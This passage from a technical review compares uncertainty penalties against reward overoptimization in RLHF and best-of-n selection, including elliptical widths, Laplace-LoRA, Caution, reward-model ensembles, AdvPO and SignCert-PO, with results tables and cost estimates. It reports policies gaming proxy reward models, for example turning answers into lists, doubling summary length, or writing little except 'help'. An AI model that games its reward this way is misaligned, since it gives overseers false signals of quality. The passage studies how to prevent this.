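If the gold rewards are 1.9 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.6 for C, only coefficients between 0.75 and 1.5 select the best response, A. A larger coefficient selects C, which is still better than B, the response selected without a penalty. With other gold rewards, too strong a penalty could be worse than none, because a very large coefficient selects the response with the smallest width regardless of its reward.

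A variance penalty uses the squared width, which changes the range of safe coefficients. The squares are 0.09, 1.21 and 0.01, so A is selected for any $\gamma$ between about 0.54 and 3.75. Squaring widens the gap between B and the others and narrows the one between A and C. This suits problems where a few candidates are far more uncertain than the rest.

### A last-layer penalty on human ratings

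Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, penalize best-of-n candidates using a close relative of the elliptical width. Their main concern is that some annotators choose the better response more reliably than others. They give annotator $i$ a scale $s_i$, predicted from traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models, and multiply the reward gap by it:

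$$P(y_c\succ y_r) = \sigma\big(s_i\,[r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)]\big)$$

An annotator with a scale of 2 chooses as if the gap were twice as large. One with a scale of 0 guesses, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the worse response. The method fits the reward head and the scales together by alternating small updates to each.

The penalty comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the recorded choices changes with the weights. In the notation used for the Laplace approximation, the penalized reward is

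$$\hat r(x,y)-q\sqrt{e^\top F^{-1}e},\qquad F=\sum_i s_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top - A$$

where $p_i$ now includes the annotator's scale and $q = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. $F$ is the last-layer Laplace matrix $H$ without its ridge, with two changes. Comparisons count for more when the annotator's scale is large, and the matrix $A$ allows for error in the estimated scales, which can only widen the intervals.

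The data came from PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Liu and colleagues converted the ratings into 42,306 comparisons and trained on 80% of them. They took 2,048-dimensional embeddings from OPT-1.3B, a pretrained language model, and fitted only the head to the preferences. This meets the theory's requirement for fixed embeddings, though frozen embeddings from general language models did comparatively badly in *RewardUQ*.

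For the selection test, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model wrote 128 responses to each of 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing RLHF methods. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, gave the gold rewards. In most gold-reward tests, the gold model also labels the proxy's training data, but here people labeled it. Some of the gap between the proxy and gold models may therefore reflect different preferences, which no uncertainty width could detect.

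Liu and colleagues added the penalty to four selection rules:

- plain best-of-n;
- a Wasserstein rule, which penalizes a response for its average distance from the responses the generator tends to write;
- a KL rule, which penalizes responses that the generator considers improbable;
- a length rule, which penalizes short responses.

Each rule used the same fitted reward head with and without the uncertainty penalty, so the gains isolate the penalty's effect better than the AdvPO comparisons do. The table gives the gold reward for plain best-of-n, then the change from adding the penalty to each rule.

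| $n$ | Plain gold reward | Change: plain | Change: Wasserstein | Change: KL | Change: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | +1.7 | −1.2 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| 40 | 294.7 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +0.3 | +3.3 |
| 60 | 276.2 | +5.7 | +12.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| 80 | 258.9 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +4.3 |
| 128 | 244.3 | +5.5 | +3.4 | −1.1 | +0.8 |

The penalty raised the gold reward in 17 of 20 cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 20 cases share the same prompts and reward head, and the results have no error bars.

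The gains are also small. Plain best-of-n lost 50.5 points of gold reward between $n = 40$ and $n = 128$, and the penalized version lost 50.1. The penalty raised gold reward slightly but barely reduced overoptimization. The Wasserstein rule, which uses no uncertainty estimate, scored 64 to 134 points higher than plain best-of-n at the same $n$, at least 12 times the gain from the penalty.

### Why the penalty did so little

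One possible reason is that the penalty was nearly the same for every candidate. Liu and colleagues give two examples of 95% intervals for the difference in reward between two models' answers. The interval runs from −1.138 to 1.183 for a film review and from 0.384 to 2.708 for a cocktail recipe. Both are 2.32 points wide, although the prompts and answers have little in common. Two examples are too few to show that this is typical, but if most responses have similar widths, subtracting a multiple of the width will seldom change the winner.

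The penalty is likely to vary little between responses to the same prompt. These responses share much of their embedding, and a matrix built from embedding differences contains little information about the shared part, so that part adds a large width to every response. Suppose the shared part has a width of 10, and two candidates differ from it in independent directions by widths of 1 and 3. Their total widths are $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ and $\sqrt{109} \approx 10.44$. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of only 0.39, although the candidates' own uncertainty differs by 2.

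Subtracting the candidates' mean embedding before computing the width would remove most of the shared part. The mean would serve as the reference vector from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, chosen separately for each prompt, and would require almost no computation.

The penalty is also too small. A 95% interval is meant to cover the reward of one response chosen in advance, and its lower end is above the true reward 2.5% of the time. Among 128 candidates, this would happen for about three on average, and best-of-n tends to select them. To cover every possible response at once, the ellipsoid would have to contain the whole reward head. In 2,048 dimensions, that takes a radius of about 45, compared with the 1.96 used for a 95% interval.

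Liu and colleagues use such an ellipsoid to prove that the policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. Their bound depends on the width of the best responses' average embedding. If those embeddings cancelled out across prompts, the bound would be zero even though each response still had an uncertain reward. The usual argument for a per-response penalty replaces this width with the average of the individual widths, which don't cancel. The rate is still $1/\sqrt N$, but the constant can be much larger.

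### The policy in the dual active learning paper

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, also proposes a pessimistic policy. Its penalty is the width of the policy's average embedding over all prompts, so it is closer to AdvPO without references than to a per-response penalty. The paper tests this policy only in simulations with ten or fewer features, not on language-model embeddings.

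One of these simulations shows a problem with measuring widths from the origin. Its four possible responses have embeddings $(0.2, 0, 0.1)$, $(0.1, -0.9, 0.1)$, $(0.2, 0.1, -0.1)$ and $(0, 0.1, 0)$. The last is the best, but it does not appear in the training data. As in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's example, the loss from choosing the response with the highest estimated reward stayed constant as the dataset grew.

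The other three responses have the same coordinate along the direction $(-9, 1, 0.5)$, so comparisons among them contain no information about that direction. Their coordinate is 17.5 times as large as that of the response missing from the data. A width computed from embedding differences therefore penalizes these three responses most, and pessimism favours the missing one. This choice is correct here only because the best response happens to lie near the origin.

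The experiments on language-model embeddings use the information matrix to decide which comparisons to label. Liu, Shi and Sun took 3,072-dimensional embeddings from Gemma-7b-it, an instruction-tuned model, and selected 5,000 comparisons from PRISM. At each step, their method picks the comparison and annotator that most increase the determinant of the information matrix $H$. For a comparison with embedding difference $z$ and weight $w$,

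$$\det(H+w\,zz^\top)=\det(H)\,\big(1+w\,z^\top H^{-1}z\big)$$

so the method looks for a large squared width, much as a bandit algorithm seeks out uncertain options. The weight is $w = s^2p(1-p)$, which means that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. For two responses 2 points apart, an annotator with a scale of 1 has a weight of 0.105 and one with a scale of 2 has a weight of 0.071, because the second annotator's choice is almost certain in advance.

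The paper then reports a best-of-n test without a penalty. For each prompt, the reward model picks the response with the highest predicted reward from two to four candidates, and the score is the average human rating of the chosen responses. With comparisons labelled in batches of 50, the method scored 69.7, against 68.7 for random selection of comparisons and annotators. With batches of 100, the scores were 69.8 and 69.3. There is no obvious reason for batch size to affect random selection, yet its score differed by 0.57 points between the two tests, more than the method's 0.51-point lead with batches of 100.

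Choosing only the comparisons this way, and the annotators at random, gave a score of 68.4 at both batch sizes, slightly below fully random selection. The width alone therefore showed no clear benefit, even for choosing which comparisons to label.

### Uncertainty beyond the last layer

The last-layer width treats the embedding as fixed and asks how wrong the head might be. Yang and colleagues also allow for error in how the network computes the embedding. They fine-tune a reward model with LoRA and apply the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. With $\Sigma$ for the resulting covariance of those weights, the variance of a response's reward is

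$$\Lambda(x,y)=g^\top\Sigma\,g,\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,r_\theta(x,y)$$

where $\theta$ contains the adapter weights and $g$ is the gradient at their trained values. If only the head could vary, the gradient of $\phi^\top e$ with respect to $\phi$ would be $e$, and $\Lambda$ would be the square of the last-layer Laplace width. Laplace-LoRA replaces that embedding with a gradient through the network's adapters. Two responses with identical final embeddings always have the same last-layer width, but they can have different values of $\Lambda$ because the network reached those embeddings in different ways. This could catch unfamiliar text that happens to get an ordinary-looking embedding. The price is a gradient calculation for every response, whereas the width needs only the embedding already computed for the reward.

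The gold-reward test followed Coste and colleagues' design, with the same number of prompts and responses. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the generator 1.4 billion and the proxy 70 million. One pool of $N$ responses can produce the whole curve, because the average result of best-of-n over all subsets of size $n$ has an exact formula. With $G_k$ for the gold reward of the response that ranks $k$-th from the top by penalized reward, it is

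$$R(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-n+1} q_k\,G_k,\qquad q_k=\binom{N-k}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

The weight $q_k$ is the probability that this response has the highest penalized reward in a random subset of $n$ responses. When $n$ is small, many responses contribute to the sum, so the estimate has little noise. At $n = N$, only one response per prompt contributes, so the right-hand end of the curve is less reliable.

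Yang and colleagues report the results by $n$ as curves, not numbers. With the ordinary reward model, gold reward rose with $n$ and then began to fall at large $n$. Penalizing the standard deviation or the variance improved gold reward. Both penalties lowered the selected responses' proxy reward more as $n$ grew, as expected if sampling more responses turns up more uncertain ones. The two penalties performed about equally well, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at smaller $n$.

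Combining the method with an ensemble improved on the ensemble alone. However, the formula for the combined uncertainty treats the members' errors as independent and adds up each member's own variance, but ignores disagreement between their average scores. If five members each have low variance and give a response average scores of 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1, the formula gives it almost no penalty. The members' errors are probably also correlated, which would make the combined variance too small. A version that includes the disagreement would be easy to compute from the same models.

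These results support uncertainty penalties in best-of-n, but they don't test the elliptical width. A last-layer version on the same proxy would have shown how much the deeper layers contribute.

### Distance from typical responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, change both the uncertainty measure and the data it refers to. Their method, caution, adapts a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for visiting situations where a predictor network makes large errors. Caution penalizes such errors. A small predictor network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for responses sampled from the generator. For a new response, the uncertainty is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features:

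$$U(x,y)=\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the output of a chosen layer of the frozen reward model, and $P$ is the predictor's estimate of that output. The elliptical width compares a response with the reward model's training data, using only the response's last-layer embedding, while Caution compares it with the generator's typical responses, using features from any layer and no data matrix. Caution also requires training a second network and running it on every candidate, which takes compute comparable to scoring with the reward model.

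The two measures are related in a linear case. Suppose the predictor learns to reproduce its input by ridge regression on vectors with data matrix $M$. Its error on a new vector $u$ is $\lambda M^{-1}u$, so its squared error is $\lambda^2 u^\top M^{-2}u$, while the squared width is $u^\top M^{-1}u$. With $M = \mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, the squared width is 100 times as large for $(0,2)$ as for $(2,0)$, and the squared prediction error is 10,000 times as large, so Caution would separate familiar from unfamiliar directions more sharply than the width would.

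Yu and colleagues analyse a simplified setting with linear rewards. Under strong assumptions about the reward model and predictor, the penalized choice has a higher true reward than the plain best-of-n choice, and the difference grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. As $n$ grows, the gap between the true rewards of the penalized choice and the best candidate also shrinks toward zero relative to the best candidate's reward.

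A Gaussian example shows how the penalty can raise the true reward of the selected response. Let each response have two independent standard normal features, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The true reward is $u_1$, but the reward model gives $u_1 + u_2$. Among 512 candidates, the highest true reward averages about 3.0. Plain best-of-n selects equally for both features, so the response it picks has an average true reward of about 2.15. Subtracting a penalty of $u_2^2$ weakens selection for the misleading feature $u_2$ and raises that average to about 2.8.

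The penalty has to apply to the right feature. If it were $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, the highest possible score would be at $u_1 = u_2 = 0.5$, and the true reward would drop to about 0.5, far below that of plain best-of-n. Penalizing everything unusual can also remove the qualities that make a response excellent. The elliptical width has the same weakness if the training data cover a useful feature as thinly as a misleading one.

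The experiments measured accuracy instead of gold reward, so biases shared by two reward models could not distort the measurement. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per problem for GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any $n$, then the accuracy at $n = 512$, in percent.

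| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward and caution | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

Adding caution greatly reduced the decline at large $n$ on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, and modestly reduced it on MATH-500. But caution alone, which ignores the reward and returns the most predictable answer, did better than the combination on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, GSM8K, the combination did only about a point better. Typical answers are probably correct more often on such problems, for the same reason that a majority vote works. The results are therefore better evidence for choosing typical answers than for correcting a reward model's scores.

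Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far worse than guessing. The reward model may have given high scores to answers in a format the grader couldn't parse. If so, some of caution's gain could come from selecting answers in a familiar format instead of answers with better reasoning.

A further comparison on GSM8K supports using a reward model's own features. Yu and colleagues trained another predictor to reproduce the output of a random network. With the uncertainty weighted four times as heavily as the reward, and both rescaled to the same variance, accuracy at $n = 512$ was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with random ones. Reward alone gave 71.2%. The reward model's features evidently help to identify bad answers. This is encouraging for the elliptical width, which relies on the same kind of features.

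The choice of comparison data may matter more than the formula. Liu and colleagues' Wasserstein rule also favours responses close to what the generator usually writes, and it gained far more than their last-layer penalty. Huang and colleagues similarly limit how far the distribution of selected responses can move from the generator's, which prevented the decline at large $n$ on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues object that such a limit treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model scores them correctly. Much the same objection applies to Caution, because its predictor is not trained to identify the reward model's mistakes.

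Researchers could test this directly with the elliptical width. Computing $M_D$ doesn't require labels, so they could build one matrix from the reward model's training data and another from the generator's responses, then compare the two penalties on the same candidates.

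## Comparison with ensembles on gold reward and compute

Ensembles are the main alternative to the elliptical width, and researchers had tested them on language models before Zhang and colleagues proposed the width. Scoring a response with several reward models takes much more compute than calculating one model's width. The extra compute could be worthwhile if disagreement between the models reveals errors that the width misses or leads to better policies.

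### Early gold-reward results

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2023, with models that are small by today's standards. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, each of the five proxies had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. They compared plain averaging, the lowest of the five scores and the variance penalty. In best-of-n with $n = 12{,}500$, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. Gold reward never declined with the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but it did decline under plain averaging when there were wrong labels.

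These percentages compare end points. By $n = 12{,}500$, a single proxy's gold reward has fallen from its peak, so part of the 75% is a loss that sampling fewer responses could have avoided.

In PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed the rest without a noticeable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 and performed much worse as a result. With wrong labels, disagreement grew about 2.5 times during training under plain averaging, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with a coefficient of 0.1.

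The method was easy to tune, since most reasonable penalty coefficients worked. A fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, while a fifth added little. Ensembles still improved on single proxies of 1.3 billion parameters. However, the experiment had no single 220-million-parameter proxy to compare with five 44-million-parameter proxies, so it can't show whether five small models are better than one larger model that uses the same compute for scoring. Coste and colleagues argued that a larger reward model would require expensive pretraining, but developers can now download pretrained models in many sizes.

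### Ensembles that share a network

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* puts three linear heads on one network. Under PPO, this model's gold reward was similar to that of an ensemble of three separate reward models and higher than that of a single one. The three-headed model needed one pass over the preference data, while each separate model needed three.

This design is closely related to the elliptical width, because the heads share one embedding. For heads $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ with average $\bar\phi$, the variance of their scores is

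$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\phi_k^\top e-\bar\phi^\top e\big)^2 = e^\top S\,e,\qquad S=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\phi_k-\bar\phi)(\phi_k-\bar\phi)^\top$$

The squared width has the same form, with $M_D^{-1}$ in place of $S$. Three heads differ from their average in at most two independent directions, so $S$ has rank at most 2. If an embedding is perpendicular to both directions, all three heads give it the same score, however unfamiliar the response is. The width covers every direction and needs no extra heads.

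The result is encouraging for single-network methods. An average of linear heads is itself a linear head, so the improvement over a single model probably came from pessimism where the heads disagreed, or from the effect of training the network with three heads.

A LoRA ensemble falls between these designs, since its members share the original weights but each has its own small adapter. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too similar. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards diversity. It stacks one of the two matrices from each adapter into a larger matrix $A$ and increases

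$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of $A$. If two adapters each contribute the row $(1,0)$, the ratio is 1. With rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, it is $\sqrt2$. The term pushes adapters to use different directions, but different weights don't guarantee different errors.

Zhai and colleagues subtract the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores from the reward and keep a separate KL penalty. They argue that KL alone protects poorly against bad responses that the policy rarely writes. If a response is half as likely under the policy as under the starting model, its KL term is negative and its reward rises by $0.69\beta$. A per-response uncertainty penalty doesn't depend on these probabilities.

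Zhai and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a 350-million-parameter reward model and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, the policy and reward model had 7 billion parameters each. They report that the penalty eliminated overoptimization and improved gold reward. The dialogue result is less convincing because the gold model had only 3 billion parameters. They chose it for its larger training set, but that set included the same dialogue preferences, so the reward model and gold model could easily have learned the same mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, AdvPO beat a LoRA ensemble by wide margins.

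### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

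The 25 models had nearly equal accuracy on validation data but often disagreed on text selected by optimization. Two models with different pretraining gave the highest score to different candidates, out of 16, more than half the time. Models that shared a pretrained network agreed more often, and they gave inflated scores to one another's top candidates.

Ensembles also did better when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n on TL;DR with 3-billion-parameter reward models, a larger T5 model preferred the selected summary to the starting model's summary 90% of the time when the members had different pretraining, compared with 87.3% when they had only different fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. The ensembles averaged their members' scores, and none of the three results used an uncertainty penalty. Averaging usually matched or beat the pessimistic rules, though pessimism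 had a slight advantage with smaller models on TL;DR. Much of an ensemble's benefit can therefore come from more accurate scores, which a width computed from one reward model doesn't provide.

Under reinforcement learning, gold reward eventually fell for many single reward models and for many ensembles whose members shared pretraining. For ensembles whose members were pretrained differently, it fell only with the smallest reward models. The gold reward model had learned from the same preference data as the other reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data, as a judge. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization. A gold model trained on the same preferences can therefore make a defence against overoptimization look better than it is.

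Even the most diverse ensembles failed to prevent five habits:

- On the helpfulness task, about half the policy's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- On a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became much shorter.
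- On the same task, they also included fewer numbers.

All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so the problem could not be detected from their disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty well where the preferred choice is unclear, but can underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### What the width would miss

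The width can miss these errors too, because it is small for kinds of response that are common in the training data, even if the reward model overrates them. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their helpfulness reward models on about 22,000 comparisons, or 44,000 responses, of which about 3,520 were lists. Suppose a prose answer has embedding $(1,0)$ and a list has $(1,1)$. The widths are then about 0.005 for prose and 0.017 for a list. At $b = 3.9$, the largest value that Zhang and colleagues tried, switching entirely from prose to lists increases the penalty by less than 0.05 points per response.

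Building the matrix from embedding differences wouldn't help here. If lists occur independently in the two responses, about 3,240 pairs contain exactly one list, so the width along the list direction is still only 0.018. The comparisons contain plenty of information about a list's average effect but may not show when a list is appropriate.

Extrapolation causes a similar problem. Let $L$ be a response's length relative to the average, and suppose the training responses are spread evenly between $L = 0.5$ and $L = 1.5$. Let the true reward be $3L - L^2$, which peaks at $L = 1.5$. The longer response is then better in every training pair, and a linear reward head learns a slope of about 1. If the policy writes responses three times the average length, their predicted reward is about 2 points higher than an average response's, but their true reward is 2 points lower.

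With 44,000 training responses and embeddings $(1,L)$, such a response has a width of

$$U\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{44{,}000}\Big(1+\frac{(3-1)^2}{1/12}\Big)}\approx 0.033$$

The penalty at $b = 3.9$ is 0.13 points, but the error is 4 points. Reward models with different seeds would learn nearly the same slope, so an ensemble would miss the error as well. The data determine the slope precisely, but they don't show that the relationship bends outside the range they cover. More comparisons of the same lengths wouldn't help, because they would make both uncertainty estimates smaller.

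The width has an advantage over an ensemble in directions with no training data. With fixed embeddings, training never changes a head's weight along such a direction, so each ensemble member keeps its random initial weight there. If these weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a response 2 units along the empty direction gets scores that differ by only about 0.04 points. With a ridge of 1, the same response has a width of 2 and a penalty of 7.8 points at $b = 3.9$. In practice, reward-model training also changes the embeddings, which could make ensemble members disagree more.

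Eisenstein and colleagues call for uncertainty estimates that explicitly represent how far text has moved from the preference data. The width does this only for changes that the embedding reflects. They also object that worst-case methods such as AdvPO account for too few comparisons but not for flaws in what the network learned during pretraining. If a bad response has an embedding similar to that of a good one, its reward and width will both be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't compute widths for their policies' responses, so it is unclear which of the five habits the width would have detected.

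Biased labels are beyond both methods, since more data would only teach every reward model the same bias.

### Costs for a 7B reward model

The difference in memory use is clearer. A reward model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 14 GB. If its embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the inverse data matrix has $4{,}096^2$, or 16.8 million, entries. At 32 bits each, they take up 67 MB, about 0.5% of the reward model's size.

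Scoring takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a prompt and response totaling 500 tokens take about 7 trillion operations. Computing the width adds about 34 million, because the number of operations it needs grows with the square of the embedding's length, not with the size of the network. The table shows what each method adds to a single reward model, with five members in each ensemble and LoRA adapters at 1% of the model's size.

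| Added cost | Elliptical width | LoRA ensemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 67 MB | about 0.6 GB | 56 GB |
| Operations per response | 34 million | 28 trillion | 28 trillion |
| Preparation | one scoring pass over the training data | training four more adapters | training four more models |
| Training data needed after reward-model training | yes, to build the matrix | no | no |

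LoRA saves memory but not scoring time, since each adapter changes the calculation throughout the network and so needs its own forward pass. Zhang and colleagues make the same point. The three-headed model saves both memory and scoring time.

Most of the computation for the width goes into the pass over the training data. For 50,000 comparisons with 500 tokens per response, this pass takes about $7\times10^{17}$ operations, or half an hour on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Inverting the matrix then takes about as many operations as scoring ten tokens. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as scoring, so training four more full reward models, each for a single pass over the data, would take about 12 times as much computation as preparing the width.

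An ensemble whose members were pretrained separately would take far more compute. If pretraining uses a trillion tokens, each new member needs 20,000 times as many tokens as one pass over these comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models so that other researchers wouldn't have to repeat the work, but few developers could pretrain that many models at 7 billion parameters.

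Ensemble members also need comparable scores. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary, so two equally good models can differ by 5 points on every response to the same prompt. The lowest-score rule would then always use the same model for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small loss term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero. The width doesn't need this correction because it comes from one model.

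Access to the reward model's training data may be the width's most serious practical limitation. Ono and colleagues point out that developers who use someone else's reward model often can't get these data. However, computing a width requires only the inverse matrix, so a developer who releases a reward model could include the matrix as a 67 MB file.

### AdvPO and an ensemble head to head

In their evaluation of SignCert-PO, published in 2026, Ono and colleagues used a gold-reward test to compare AdvPO with an ensemble penalty. The baseline was Dr.GRPO with a KL penalty but no uncertainty correction. They also tested behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which discourages the policy from writing text unlikely to come from the model that generated the training data.

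The test used two datasets, TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, and policies from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Each proxy reward model was the same size as its policy. For the 1B and 1.5B policies, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the final responses. For the 2.8B and 3B policies, GPT-4.1 Nano did the labeling and judging. The ensemble had three smaller reward models, whose combined size ranged from about the same as AdvPO's single model to 1.5 times as large.

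The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the gold judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response from the dataset. Entries with a standard deviation are means over three runs with different seeds, and the others come from one run. P stands for Pythia and Q for Qwen2.5.

| Method | TL;DR, P 1B | TL;DR, Q 1.5B | TL;DR, P 2.8B | TL;DR, Q 3B | AlpacaFarm, Q 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Q 3B |
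|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 25.2 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 0.4 | 37.8 ± 0.7 | 47.9 ± 0.6 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 42.3 ± 4.0 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 ± 3.6 | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 ± 1.2 | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 58.1 ± 1.0 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 ± 7.0 | 48.6 ± 0.9 |
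| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 66.0 ± 1.9 | 72.0 ± 4.2 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 48.6 ± 2.1 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

AdvPO beat the ensemble in four of the six settings. Its largest leads were 41 and 31 points, both with Pythia models, although the 31-point lead comes from single runs. With Qwen2.5 3B on TL;DR, it led by 8 points. In the other three settings, the gap was at most 2.3 points in either direction, which is too small to mean much given the variation between runs.

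The ensemble did surprisingly badly, falling below the unpenalized baseline in all four TL;DR settings. In Coste and colleagues' PPO tests, pessimistic ensembles always matched or beat a single proxy. Three full-size 1B reward models did no better than the smaller ones with Pythia 1B, at 5.9% in a single run, so member size may not explain the result. The ensemble also had three members instead of five, and Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gap in performance between three and four. In one sample from this setting, the ensemble-trained policy writes little except "help" repeatedly. This suggests that the three members shared an error, so AdvPO's lead may partly reflect an unusually weak ensemble.

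### AdvPO against the unpenalized baseline

AdvPO beat Dr.GRPO in five settings, though by only 0.1 points with Qwen2.5 3B on TL;DR. Its leads of 9.1 and 6.3 points on AlpacaFarm arose mostly because Dr.GRPO made the policy worse than the starting model. AdvPO prevented most of that decline but did little to improve the policy, finishing 1.8 points below the starting model in one setting and 0.7 above it in the other.

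With Pythia 1B on TL;DR, much of AdvPO's 26-point lead also comes from the collapse of the baseline, Dr.GRPO. Dr.GRPO averaged 55.8% at its best point during training, well above AdvPO's final 47.0%. Finding that point requires the gold judge, but so did tuning AdvPO. AdvPO may also have peaked above its final score, but Ono and colleagues don't report its peak. DPO, which uses no separate reward model, ended at 49.2%.

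Ono and colleagues also did better with a simpler version of SignCert-PO, which weights responses only by how far their reward is from the group average, without using their embeddings. It reached 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method. The embeddings seem to have helped, but most of SignCert-PO's gain over the baseline didn't depend on them. Retraining the reward model as the policy changed, with no other defence, gave 57.6% in a single run.

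AdvPO outperformed Dr.GRPO except with Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, where it scored 58.1% against 66.9%. The proxy was much more reliable in this setting, agreeing with the gold judge on 65.8% of response pairs during Dr.GRPO training. The Pythia 1B proxy agreed on 52.9%, which was close to guessing. AdvPO probably removed real improvements along with false ones. Consistent with this, SignCert-PO's win rate in the same setting fell from 66.0% to 53.6% as its correction became stronger. The right constraint could still help, since BSPO reached 78.3%.

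Extra preference data helped even more. With about five times as many comparisons, Dr.GRPO rose from 66.9% to 94.5% with Qwen2.5 1.5B, and from 21.0% to 63.3% with Pythia 1B. A gold model can label the added pairs cheaply, but human labels would cost far more than any of the uncertainty corrections.

### How far to trust the comparison

In the Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B settings on TL;DR, Ono and colleagues repeated the whole process for each seed, including the starting model, preference data, proxy and policy. The standard deviations therefore include variation from all these stages, not just the final training run. The 2.8B and 3B results are weaker evidence because AdvPO and the ensemble each have only one run on TL;DR.

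Tuning by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts favours methods with more settings to try. SignCert-PO had six settings, AdvPO four and BSPO three. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO's final win rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on the share of responses whose advantages it reversed. A developer without a gold judge could easily pick a setting that does no better than Dr.GRPO.

The choice of judge changed the size of the gaps between methods but not their order. With Gemma 3 27B, a Google model unrelated to the policies and reward models, judging the Pythia 1B responses on TL;DR, AdvPO scored 25.1%, Dr.GRPO 13.3% and the ensemble 3.5%. AdvPO's lead over BSPO shrank from 6.6 points to 3.2, which is within the variation between runs.

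In these results, as in Zhang and colleagues' own comparisons, AdvPO tends to beat ensembles of similar total size. The results don't isolate the effect of the elliptical width, because the test had no per-response penalty based on it. *RewardUQ*, which compared uncertainty estimates without policy training, found that neither its Bayesian linear head nor ensembles were consistently better.

### Why AdvPO took longer

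AdvPO was the slowest method that Ono and colleagues timed, although in theory it requires little computation. The table gives the average number of seconds per training step on eight GPUs.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | 10.93 | 16.32 |
| BSPO | 9.92 | 13.37 |
| SignCert-PO | 7.47 | 10.78 |
| Ensemble penalty | 7.48 | 10.76 |
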